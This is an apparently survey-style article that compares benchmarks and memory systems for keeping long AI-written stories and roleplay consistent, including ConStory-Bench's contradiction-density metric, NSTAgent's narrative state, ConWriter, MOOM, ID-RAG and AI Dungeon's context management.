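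The explanation based on training is plausible, but NCP-Bench doesn't test it. The explanation also can't account for the differences between the six models, whose average runs ranged from 3 turns to 33, because all six learned to predict text. The best support for it comes from the reinforcement learning experiment described earlier, in which rewarding a small model for consistency made its characters much more consistent.

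The results with the cooperative player partly support the third explanation. Without pressure from the player, commitment conflicts per turn fell by about five sixths and fact conflicts by more than half, but fact conflicts still occurred about once every 80 turns. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of false claims, because an adversarial player attempts stranger actions too, and these are harder to narrate even when the player isn't lying. Testing a player who attempts difficult actions but never lies would separate the two effects. CoC-Seduce ran a similar test by changing only the wording of each action, and found that bad arguments alone caused many more errors.

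### After the first contradiction

NCP-Bench ends a game at its first confirmed conflict, however small. In the game based on *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, the narrator described an inflated raft as deflated. Most players would barely notice this error, but it counts as much as letting Stark escape in armour he hasn't built.

Human game masters make such mistakes too, and they repair them. If Odo runs up the stairs on his bad knee, the player may object, and the game master can apologise and have him limp instead. A quick-witted game master might decide that Odo has been exaggerating the injury to avoid guard duty. The game continues, and the correction may not make it any worse for the players.

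A survival curve can't distinguish a narrator who repairs mistakes from one who doesn't. Suppose a narrator has a 4.2% chance of breaking a consistent world on each turn, and a chance *r* of repairing a broken one. Over a long game, the world is consistent for a share of turns equal to

*r* / (*r* + 0.042)

The world is consistent 92% of the time if *r* is 50%, but only 54% of the time if *r* is 5%. Both narrators would have the same survival curve, but players would enjoy the first much more. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* provides some evidence that models are closer to the second, since its agents rarely recovered from a first error. Those agents had no player to point out their mistakes, though, and a player's objection could make repair more likely.

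Ma and colleagues had a practical reason to stop at a contradiction, since the auditor then no longer has a single set of facts to check replies against. If the ledger has Dallas on the bridge and the latest reply has him in the doorway, the next reply will contradict one of them. A benchmark that continued could record both versions and count the turns until the narrator explained the change or settled on one version.

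## ConStory-Bench and NSTAgent on contradictions in long stories

NCP-Bench narrators have to handle players who lie and rush ahead, but a model writing a story alone introduces any contradictions itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. In one prompt, a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska meets a bull moose on a late-night delivery.

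The benchmark sorts contradictions into five categories with 19 subtypes (the examples here are invented):

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements | The march to the fort takes two days, then a week |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, changing skills, forgotten abilities | Odo doesn't recognise his own captain |
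| World-building | Core rules, social norms, geography | The river moves from north of the fort to south of it |
| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities | Odo's wound moves from his left knee to his right |
| Narrative style | Perspective, tone, style | The narration switches from "he" to "I" mid-scene |

A checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini looks for these errors in four stages:

1. It scans the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might conflict.
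2. It compares the passages in pairs and classifies each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records the quotations, the reasoning and the type of error.
4. It puts the results into a standard report that gives the position of every quotation.

Longer stories have more room for error, so the main score is consistency error density (CED), the number of contradictions per 10,000 words:

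CED = contradictions / (words / 10,000)

If an 8,000-word story moves Odo's wound to the other knee and changes the length of the march, it has two contradictions and a CED of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. A model's score is the average over its stories. A single contradiction in an 800-word story gives a CED of 12.5, so very short stories can have a large effect on the average.

### Which models contradicted themselves

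The models all date from 2025 or earlier. This table shows a selection:

| Model | CED | Average words | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
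| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-5-Reasoning and GPT-4o made equally few errors per story, but GPT-5-Reasoning's stories were seven times as long. Most models wrote far less than the prompts asked for, and 17 of the 21 systems in the main comparison averaged under 6,300 words.

Nearly every model made the most consistency errors in factual details and timelines. Most models also did worst when given only a premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's CED was 0.67 on those prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening, perhaps because a model that has to invent everything has more details to keep consistent.

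The number of contradictions grew roughly in line with story length. They tended to appear around the middle of a story. For six of the seven subtypes that Li, Guo and colleagues analysed by position, the original fact came on average 20 to 24% of the way through and the contradiction 34 to 49%. This is earlier than we might expect, because the last chapters have the most established facts to contradict. The later of two points picked at random would on average be two thirds of the way through a story. The checker may have missed many late contradictions.

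Contradictions were also more common where the model's predictions were less certain. The researchers measured this uncertainty with entropy, which is high when many different next words are about equally likely. In two Qwen3 models, contradictory passages had an average entropy 12% and 19% higher than the whole text. The researchers suggest that software could run a consistency check whenever entropy rises. Some of the difference may come from the content of these passages, since a name or a date is hard to predict even when it's correct. Comparing the entropy of wrong dates with that of correct ones would show how useful entropy is for detecting contradictions.

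### Can judges spot a plot hole?

To test their checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were among those planted. Two professional web novelists found fewer than one in five, but they earned a dollar per story and checked all 200 in two days, so a careful reader would probably do much better.

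Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, gave human readers an easier job. They define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story implies is false. To create one, they picked a fact from the first act of a fairy tale or other short story and had a model rewrite the whole story with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and 207 flawed stories passed. The researchers mixed these with 207 unaltered stories and asked models whether each story had a continuity error.

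The stories averaged 731 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76% of the time, the same as a group of English students who judged a sample of 50 stories. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time, and several models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a second set of stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model, o1, was right 61% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. Longer reasoning usually helped little or not at all.

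The students mostly overlooked details, while the models also flagged contradictions that weren't there, for example when a character was only pretending to be nice or when magic appeared in a fairy tale. One model flagged a character for trying on several suits after saying he would "not try any suit more than once".

These models are old, and a judge from 2026 should do better. But even the 2,703-word stories are much shorter than those in ConStory-Bench, and the models only had to decide whether a story contained an error. For a CED score, the judge has to find every error.

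### Why longer stories looked more consistent

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, ran into this problem when they extended ConStory-Bench to stories of up to 100,000 words. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge complete stories by an early version of their own writing system:

| Target length | Contradictions reported per story | CED |
|---|---|---|
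| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the longest stories were about twice as consistent as the shortest, probably because the judge listed a smaller share of the contradictions in longer stories. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the number of possible contradictions grows at least with the square of the number of sentences. A story ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs of sentences that could conflict.

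Wan and Chen solve this by scoring about the same amount of text at every story length. They insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words and give the judge the whole story. The judge may report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker, and they calculate CED using only the words after the marker. In a 40-chapter novel, the scored window is the last four chapters. A contradiction counts if Odo's wound is in his left knee in chapter 2 and his right knee in chapter 38, but not if the wound changes knees in chapter 12.

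The judge still has to recall the early chapters. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in finished stories, with the two statements in a pair up to about 101,000 words apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all 120 pairs but put one in the wrong category. A weaker judge they had tried earlier found 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words, but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words.

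The planted statements were explicit and easy to notice, so the judge may miss more of the subtle contradictions in long stories. It also falsely reported a contradiction of the type being tested in 6 of 24 control stories, where the two planted statements agreed with each other.

One subtype, abandoned plot elements, doesn't fit the window because a thread dropped in chapter 5 may never come up again. The judge looks for abandoned elements across the whole story, but the count is still divided by the window's length, which inflates the scores of long stories. Leaving this subtype out lowers all the scores but doesn't change which method did better in the longer stories.

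### How NSTAgent keeps track of a story

Wan and Chen's NSTAgent plans a story in a fixed outline, then writes it one chapter at a time. For each chapter, the model receives the original prompt, the outline and a structured record called the narrative state, but none of the earlier chapters. To get their exact wording, it can search them or read a whole chapter.

The state has three parts:

- Character snapshots describe each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
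- Past events record things that have happened, aren't in the outline and may matter later.
- Future requirements list promises the story has made to the reader, such as an unexplained clue or a threatened confrontation.

After writing a chapter, the model submits one update. New snapshots replace old ones, and new events join the list. The list of promises changes as follows:

promises now = (earlier promises + new promises) − promises kept

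Suppose that in chapter 1 of a novel about Odo, the armoury key disappears and a crossbow bolt hits him in the left knee. In chapter 2, he limps into the kitchen and finds the key in the cook's boot. The cook admits that somebody paid her to take it.

| Part of the state | After chapter 1 | Update from chapter 2 | After chapter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odo's snapshot | In the yard, wounded in the left knee, looking for the key | Replace the snapshot | In the kitchen, wounded in the left knee, has the key, distrusts the cook |
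| Past events | A bolt hit Odo | Add: the cook took the key | A bolt hit Odo; the cook took the key |
| Promises | Reveal who took the key | Remove: who took the key. Add: who paid the cook | Reveal who paid the cook |

Each new snapshot entirely replaces the old one, so the model has to include the knee again even though nothing about it has changed. If the model leaves the knee out, the wound disappears from the snapshot, although the bolt hitting him is still recorded as a past event.

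The state grows more slowly than the story, but it still gets long. At the end of one 110,700-word novel, it held 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 unkept promises in about 18,500 words, a sixth of the novel's length.

### Four alternatives at 10,000 words

Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with four other ways to write a story. Direct generation produces the whole story in one reply. DOME stores facts in a knowledge graph as links between things (for example, Odo – wounded in – left knee) and retrieves those that seem relevant to the next chapter. StoryWriter divides the work among several agents and compresses the earlier text. RollSum uses a rolling summary, the simplest form of memory. After each chapter, the model rewrites a summary of the story so far, then writes the next chapter from the outline and that summary.

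DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged consistency and scored quality from 1 to 10. The CED figures here are instance CED, which counts every contradiction the judge reported.

| Method | CED, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CED, GPT-5.6 Luna | Quality, DeepSeek | Quality, Luna | Cost per story, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9.3 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 9.2 | $0.02 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 11.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | $0.76 |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 8.4 | $0.07 |
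| RollSum | 9.2 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 9.2 | $0.19 |
| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 | $0.17 |

The knowledge graph did worst and cost the most, since maintaining it took about 3,500 model calls per story. This result may not hold for other knowledge graphs, because Wan and Chen tested only one such system, on 20 prompts instead of 100, and had to adapt it for the comparison.

Direct generation uses few resources, but the model has to reach the full length in one reply. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts came within 20% of the target length, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

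On GPT-5.6 Luna, the rolling summary (RollSum) and NSTAgent were effectively tied. RollSum had 0.17 fewer contradictions per 10,000 words, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 in NSTAgent's favour to 1.01 in RollSum's. A strong model can apparently fit most of what matters in a 10,000-word story into an ordinary summary.

### From a short story to a novel

Only RollSum and NSTAgent could run unchanged at greater lengths:

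| Target length | RollSum, DeepSeek | NSTAgent, DeepSeek | RollSum, Luna | NSTAgent, Luna | Cost on DeepSeek (RollSum / NSTAgent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 | $0.19 / $0.17 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 | $0.36 / $0.31 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 | $0.62 / $0.64 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 | $1.39 / $1.32 |

All four CED columns rise between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Part of the rise may come from the scoring window, which covers only the end of longer stories but the whole story at 10,000 words, including opening chapters that have little earlier text to contradict. The rows from 20,000 words on are therefore easier to compare. In those rows, RollSum gets slightly worse while NSTAgent stays level or improves.

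At 100,000 words, NSTAgent's stories had 4.6 fewer contradictions per 10,000 words on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.2 fewer on GPT-5.6 Luna, and both differences are statistically significant. Their writing quality scores were also slightly higher, by 0.24 and 0.18 points respectively, but no human readers confirmed this gain.

The costs were similar because RollSum rewrites a long summary after every chapter, while NSTAgent sends much more text to the model. The provider had already processed about 60% of NSTAgent's text and charged far less for that part. Without this discount, a 100,000-word story would cost $2.28 instead of $1.32.

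NSTAgent has two forms of memory, a structured state and the ability to look back at earlier chapters. Wan and Chen removed each in turn in tests with 20,000-word stories on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. CED rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the state and to 9.8 without looking back. Without the state, the model read and searched earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31 but still made more errors, especially by leaving plot threads unfinished. Access to the earlier chapters was therefore at least as useful as the state, which suggests that a harness should keep both.

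### How memories go wrong

Rolling summaries fail because the model rewrites them so often. In one 100,000-word story, a videotape harms anyone born after 1990, so birth dates are central to the plot. Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. By chapter 36, the summary has her "born approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963. The summary was 4,278 words long, so it had room for the correct date, but the date changed somewhere in the repeated paraphrasing. When NSTAgent wrote the same story, it gave Dr. Vale a birth year of 1969, and her snapshots repeated that year through chapter 38.

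The structured state can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story NSTAgent wrote using GPT-5.6 Luna, it introduced a Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and called him Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The state update recorded the new name, and the story never mentioned Armitage again. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in RollSum's version.

NSTAgent doesn't compare new entries in the state with earlier chapters. GPT-5.6 Luna could have searched for the bishop's name, but it almost never searched. Models also rarely used a tool for correcting earlier text, calling it between 0.1 and 2.3 times per story on average. Wan and Chen suggest adding a step that checks each new entry against the text.

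### Checking before remembering

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each scene before adding it to memory. It separates what should stay fixed, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' attributes, from what changes, such as events, relationships and unresolved plot threads. Before writing a scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what must not happen.

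If Odo is chasing a smuggler, for example, the list might record that his knee is wounded, that the smuggler must reach the tower, and that Odo must not run. The model writes a draft, and the system checks it against the list and the memory. If Odo runs, the system has the model rewrite only the faulty sentences. The system updates the memory only if the scene passes. ConWriter also runs extra checks on scenes where the model seemed uncertain, much as Li, Guo and colleagues recommend.

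The tests used 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench and its original o4-mini checker. When stories had to be at least 12,000 words long, ConWriter cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's CED from 0.66 to 0.33. The comparison is fair because the stories were about the same length with and without ConWriter, but it is small. The scores correspond to roughly 16 contradictions across the 20 stories without ConWriter and 8 with it.

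Some of the other improvements are less impressive than they look. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, *ConWriter* reports a 79% reduction in CED, but the published averages imply that each set of 20 stories, with and without ConWriter, contained exactly one contradiction. The CED fell because the contradiction with ConWriter was in a story of about 14,000 words, while the one without it was in a story of about 3,000.

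Li, Yang and colleagues also tested DOME, whose stories were less consistent than those from direct generation in four of nine combinations of model and length. They conclude that planning and memory help only if something checks the result.

Its checks made ConWriter use 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct generation on a sample of five prompts, depending on the model. ConWriter was also unreliable with GPT-5 at 6,000 and 12,000 words. After repeated requests for corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place and sometimes fixed them but missed the required length.

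### Why the scores differ tenfold

Every model in ConStory-Bench's original comparison scored below 4, while most of Wan and Chen's results are between about 5 and 12 (lower scores are better). The higher scores don't mean that newer models are worse at telling stories, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores also differed widely between two papers. Without any memory system, it scored 0.66 at 12,000 words in ConWriter's tests and 9.3 at 10,000 words in Wan and Chen's.

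The counting rule explains a small part of the gap. According to Wan and Chen, ConStory-Bench's published code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur at least once in a story. If Odo's wound moves from one knee to the other three times, that counts as one error under this rule and three under instance CED. Wan and Chen also report a score of 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash under the original rule, which is still more than nine times as high as 0.66.

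Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the judges and their instructions. The o4-mini checker found 55% of the errors planted to test it. If it found the same share here, the corrected score would be 0.66 / 0.55 = 1.2. Its missed errors would then explain only part of the gap, unless natural errors are much harder to find than planted ones.

The prompt can greatly change how many contradictions the same judge reports. Wan and Chen ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice on 20 stories, both times telling it to report only contradictions that came after a marker. One run marked every chapter, and the other had no marker. Marking every chapter nearly tripled the number of reports. Wan and Chen checked the reports by hand and found that about the same share were correct in both runs, so the extra reports included many real contradictions.

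DeepSeek-V4-Pro also counts some errors more than once. In the planting test, it listed each contradiction under about four subtypes on average, which raises the score under either counting rule. If it did the same with natural errors, counting each error once would reduce DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 6.2 to about 1.6, close to the corrected 1.2. This estimate is rough because the planted statements were unusually conspicuous and the judge often flagged the inserted text for its style as well.

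CED is therefore useful for comparing systems under the same judge and instructions, but not as an absolute count. Taken literally, GPT-5-Reasoning's 0.113 would mean one contradiction every 88,000 words, about the length of a novel, but a more thorough judge would almost certainly find more.

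## Memory for dialogues of hundreds of turns

In a long roleplay, the player supplies many of the facts, nobody knows where the story is going, and any detail may matter later. A dialogue memory system therefore has less basis for choosing what to keep than NSTAgent, which writes novels from an outline and invents every fact it has to remember. MOOM, a research system, stores the plot and what the user has revealed about themselves. ID-RAG stores a description of the agent's own character. The commercial game AI Dungeon splits a limited context window among several kinds of memory and leaves part of the memory management to its players.

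### Plot summaries and a profile of the user

*MOOM* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats a roleplay as a story that a user and a model write together. Following the novelist E. M. Forster, it takes plot and character as the core of a story, and its system has a separate branch for each.

The plot branch summarises the dialogue in layers. It collects six turns into a packet, has a language model summarise every five packets, and then has it summarise every five summaries. A dialogue of 600 turns would look like this:

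| Layer | Made from | Turns covered by each | Number after 600 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets of raw dialogue | 6 turns | 6 | 100 |
| Summaries | 5 packets | 30 | 20 |
| Higher-level summaries | 5 summaries | 150 | 4 |

A "turn" in these figures is probably a single message, because the paper elsewhere defines a round as two consecutive turns. If so, 600 turns are about 300 exchanges.

The character branch builds a profile of the user, with fixed headings such as name, profession and preferences. At regular intervals, a model reads the recent dialogue and fills in whatever it can. The system then merges the new values into the existing profile in one of three ways:

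- Simple rules handle most headings. A new name overwrites the old one, while a new skill joins the list of skills.
- Some headings can contradict each other, such as favourite animals and disliked animals. Here the software measures how similar the values are in meaning and deletes the outdated one if they match. If a user who used to like cats now dislikes them, "cats" disappears from the favourites.
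- A language model merges the values that are too complex for either method.

Using rules for most of the profile saves time. With the same underlying model, three competing systems took between 1.5 and 3 times as long as MOOM. But overwriting an entry with the latest statement is risky in a game where players lie in character, because the statement may be false. If a smuggler tells Odo that he is a physician, the system might change the smuggler's profession in the profile.

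### Forgetting by score

The layers compress the plot, but the number of summaries still grows with the dialogue. To limit the total, MOOM gives every memory a score on each round (one message and its reply, which is a turn in the sense used elsewhere here) and keeps the memories with the highest scores:

*S* = *α* / (exp(*γ*(*c* − *b*)) + 1 − *ε*) + *β* · Σ 1 / (*c* − *r* + *ε*)

Here *c* is the current round, *b* is the round that created the memory, and the sum runs over every earlier round *r* in which the system retrieved it. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. A memory gets a small bonus for being new and a larger bonus for each time the system has retrieved it, and both bonuses shrink with time.

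Chen, Tang and colleagues set *α* to 0.1, *β* to 0.9 and *γ* to 1. With these values, the bonus for being new disappears almost at once:

| Memory | Score |
|---|---|
| Created this round | 0.050 |
| Created 3 rounds ago, never retrieved | 0.005 |
| Old, retrieved once, 100 rounds ago | 0.009 |
| Old, retrieved once, 10 rounds ago | 0.090 |
| Old, retrieved in each of the last 3 rounds | 1.650 |

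Under this rule, MOOM therefore mainly forgets what it has not retrieved recently. Suppose it stores an entry about the bolt in Odo's knee on turn 12 and retrieves it on each of the next eight turns, and the player then spends 120 turns in the village. At turn 140, that entry scores about 0.058, while a remark about supper that MOOM retrieved once, ten turns earlier, scores 0.090. If the memory is full, MOOM deletes the entry about the knee first, although the wound will matter more than the supper once the player returns to the fort.

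Each round, the system retrieves the 18 memories that best match the current dialogue. It records a use for the top nine and halves the scores of the other nine, while unrelated memories keep their scores. This imitates a psychological theory that recalling one memory suppresses its competitors. For example, after somebody changes their phone number, each use of the new number makes the old one harder to recall.

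The comparison works for facts that replace each other, but Odo's wounded knee, his loyalty to the captain and his refusal of bribes are all true at once. In a conversation with many memories about Odo, the memory of his knee could rank tenth and lose half its score, while a memory about the weather loses nothing. The formula has no term that carries the penalty forward, so the penalty probably affects only what the system deletes in that round.

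MOOM protects facts that have left the context window but keep coming up. It can lose facts that nobody mentions for a long time, which in a game include many injuries, promises and hidden objects.

### The ZH-4O test

To test the system, Chen, Tang and colleagues built ZH-4O, a set of 28 Chinese roleplay dialogues between people and models, averaging 600 turns. Five annotators held the conversations, with few restrictions on topic. Five others marked 1,115 pieces of information worth remembering, or about 40 per dialogue.

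The main test has 1,068 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would give a precision (the share of correct answers) of about 0.25. The model answers from the memories that a system extracted, without seeing the dialogue. The table compares MOOM with Mem0, an open-source memory tool, MemoChat, which summarises a dialogue by topic, and MemoryBank, in which memories fade over time:

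| Underlying model | Mem0 | MemoChat | MemoryBank | MOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

MOOM did better with the smallest model than the other systems did with the largest, so memory design mattered more than model size. In a version that used a small, specially trained model for the profile, precision fell from 0.83 with both branches to 0.75 with only the profile and 0.69 with only the plot summaries.

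An example from the dialogues shows how the other systems lost information. An annotator had recorded that Jerry invited Wang Hai to eat sushi in the school cafeteria. Mem0's closest memory was that Wang Hai likes different flavours of sushi, which is a preference rather than the event. MemoryBank kept the invitation but combined it with an apology, a packed lunch and a quarrel in one long entry. MOOM kept the people, the place and the sushi, though it recorded the invitation as one to breakfast.

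Chen, Tang and colleagues also compared MOOM with giving a model the dialogue itself. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with a very long context window scored 0.852 with the complete dialogue and 0.836 with MOOM's memories, a difference of about 17 questions. The 7-billion-parameter version did better with MOOM (0.831 against 0.781). The longest dialogues had about 32,000 tokens, which many current models can process in full. At this length, a memory system is mainly useful for saving money and computing power, or for helping a weaker model find relevant information.

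Recognising the right answer is also much easier than using a memory in conversation, so MOOM's 0.84 on multiple-choice questions gives too favourable an impression of how well a character would remember its user. In a separate test, the researchers inserted facts into dialogues, later prompted the model to recall them, and had a second model compare its replies with reference answers. MOOM still came first, but it scored only 1.52 out of 5, while the other three systems scored between 0.94 and 1.21.

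MOOM answered more questions correctly with a limited memory than with an unlimited one, and the researchers suggest that deleting irrelevant memories made the useful ones easier to find. But with a limit of 50 items, the score for how well the memories covered the facts marked by annotators fell from 3.17 to 1.41 out of 5. Fifty items could have held the 40 or so marked facts in a typical dialogue, so the system must have used many of them for something else.

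All these tests concern memory of the user. The paper defines the task as extracting memories related to the user, and the character branch profiles the user, not the role the model plays. A model could correctly state the player's name, trade and favourite food on turn 300 and still no longer speak in Odo's voice, or let the player try the armoury lock twice.

### ID-RAG and the agent's own identity

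*ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem in agents that keep everything in one long memory. As events pile up, the few entries that describe the agent make up less and less of the total, and trivial recent memories crowd out its core traits. *ID-RAG* therefore stores the agent's identity separately, as a graph of short statements such as "Alice – is politically – conservative". Before the model acts, the software looks up relevant parts of the identity and adds them to the prompt, a method called identity retrieval-augmented generation.

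If Odo were such an agent and a player put ten silver coins on his table, the loop might go like this:

1. Odo's agent observes the coins.
2. It retrieves related events from its ordinary memory, such as the player giving a false name at the gate.
3. It combines the observation and the events into a working memory.
4. A language model reads the working memory and decides which kinds of identity facts matter, here Odo's values and loyalties.
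5. The software searches the graph and finds "Odo – refuses – bribes" and "Odo – is loyal to – his captain". It can also fetch statements connected to these.
6. It turns the results into plain sentences and adds them to the working memory.
7. The model writes Odo's action.
8. The agent may update the graph if the experience has changed who Odo is.

The choice in step 4 can leave out a relevant statement. A query about values and loyalties would miss the statement that Odo speaks in short, sour sentences, so he might refuse the bribe in a long, polite speech. In their version, Platnick and colleagues avoided part of this problem by telling the query model to always include an agent's profession and politics. A game would need to do the same for a character's way of speaking.

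### An election with seven steps

The experiment simulated election day in a fictional town, using the Concordia library that Joshi and colleagues used for D&D. Alice, a conservative city planner, ran for mayor against Bob, a planner who favoured rapid modernisation. A third agent spread false information about Alice, and two others were voters. Each simulation had seven one-hour steps, and the researchers ran four simulations for every combination of model and memory design.

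The study compared three ways of supplying the candidates' identities. The baseline agents wrote a new self-description from their memories at each step. The ID-RAG agents retrieved selected facts from the graph, and a third group received the whole graph as text every time.

At each step, the candidates answered 20 questions about themselves, such as their profession and their view of new technology. The score measured how close their answers were in meaning to the correct ones, with a maximum of 1. For GPT-4o mini, ID-RAG raised Alice's score at the last step from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60. With both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, baseline scores fell over the simulation, which supports the idea that new events dilute an agent's identity.

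The gains are hard to interpret because ID-RAG agents could search the graph during the quiz, while the baseline agents relied on memory. Similarity in meaning is also a loose standard, since opposite answers can score as similar. A GPT-4.1 judge separately rated how well the candidates' actions fitted their identities, and Alice's ratings rose with both GPT-4o models. But the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, got ratings of about 9 out of 10 with every design while its agents were stuck in repetitive conversations, which gave them few chances to act out of character.

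ID-RAG shortened the simulations by 19% with GPT-4o, and from an average of 524 minutes to 218 with GPT-4o mini. This is some indirect evidence of better behaviour, since incoherent agents tended to get stuck in circular conversations.

Supplying the whole identity often worked better than retrieving parts of it. It improved Alice's actions more than ID-RAG did and shortened the GPT-4o simulations by 41%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, taking 409 minutes with the whole identity, perhaps because a weaker model has more trouble with irrelevant text. Bob's entire description has fewer than 200 words, so there was little reason to search it. Retrieval should become more useful for a character with a long biography, but Platnick and colleagues tested only small graphs they had written by hand.

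The baseline is also weaker than an ordinary roleplay setup, in which the system prompt supplies the persona on every turn. The experiment shows that a fixed description is better than one the agent keeps rewriting from memory, but not that a graph is better than a good system prompt.

ID-RAG prevents a character from forgetting its traits as events accumulate, but it can make the character ignore a trait that the query missed or, if the graph is fixed, forget how it has changed. If the player saves the captain's life, Odo's event memory will contain the rescue while his identity still describes a guard who distrusts the player. The update in step 8 is meant to solve this, but the researchers left it out of their experiments, along with a check that would block actions that contradict the graph.

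### What AI Dungeon puts in front of the model

AI Dungeon, a publicly available game, has had these problems since 2019. Its developer, Latitude, says it has millions of players. A player types an action, the model continues the story, and the game can go on indefinitely. But the context window is limited, and because longer prompts cost more to process, Latitude limits how much of it players can use based on their subscription.

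Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* describes how the software fills that space. Some parts go in every time if they fit, and others compete for what is left:

| Part | Who writes it | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Instructions | Player or scenario author | Always, if there is room |
| Plot Essentials (key facts) | Player or scenario author | Always, if there is room |
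| Author's Note (style and direction) | Player or scenario author | Always, if there is room |
| Story Summary | A model, with corrections by the player | Always, if there is room |
| Last action | Player or model | Always |
| Story Cards (notes on people, places and so on) | Player or scenario author, sometimes with a generator | When a trigger word appears |
| Memory Bank | A model | When a memory resembles the latest action |
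| Story history | Player and model | The most recent part that fits |

The parts that are always included can take up to 70% of the context. About 25% of the remainder goes to Story Cards, 50% to the history and 25% to the Memory Bank.

This leaves little room for history and memories when the context is small. According to Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences*, a free player using DeepSeek V4 Flash gets 2,000 tokens, while the most expensive subscriptions allow 128,000. If the fixed parts use their full 70%, the free player has 600 tokens left. The history gets 300 of them, enough for two replies at the 150 tokens Latitude suggests for many of its models. The Memory Bank gets 150, or roughly 110 words, to represent everything else that has happened.

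### How the game summarises and forgets

Latitude's *All About the Memory System* explains the two automatic forms of memory. The Memory Bank condenses each set of six actions, with the model's responses, into a short summary. It leaves out the latest six actions so that players can undo or edit them, and creates the first memory at action 12. The Story Summary covers the overall plot. A model updates it every 15 actions and compresses it when it gets too long.

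Once the story no longer fits in the context, the software scores each stored memory by how similar its meaning is to the latest action and inserts the closest matches. If the player returns to the town of Castlebrook, this should retrieve memories of Castlebrook. But it can miss memories that matter when they are about a different subject. Suppose a crossbow bolt wounds Odo in the yard, and the player later writes, "I wait at the top of the tower." That action has little in common with the memory of the bolt, so the software might not retrieve the wound that should keep Odo from running up after the player.

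When the bank is full, the game deletes the least used memories. Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits* lists a limit of 25 memories for a free account and 800 for a $99.99-a-month subscription. At six actions per memory, those limits cover 150 and 4,800 actions, so a free player starts to lose memories permanently after about action 160. As in MOOM, frequent use protects a memory, so an old one can survive indefinitely while a newer one that never matched an action is deleted.

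Summaries can also become outdated when a player edits an early event. The Story Summary keeps the old version until the player corrects it by hand. Latitude says the history is often too long for the summarising model to reread, and that redoing the summary after every edit could be expensive.

### The player as archivist

Players have to maintain the rest themselves. Latitude's *All About Story Cards* suggests writing a card for any person, place or idea that the model should remember after it scrolls out of context. The software adds a card to the context when its trigger word appears in the player's text or the model's. This works well for lore, but the player has to notice that a detail will matter later and update the card when the detail changes.

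Latitude's *How do I manage my Context?* (2026) warns that triggers match letters in the middle of words. A player who uses "Em" as a trigger for a character called Emily will also call up her card with "gems", "seem" and "them". The word "odour" would call up Odo's card. Each false match takes space from relevant cards. A card can also fail to appear, for example if the story refers to Odo only as "the guard".

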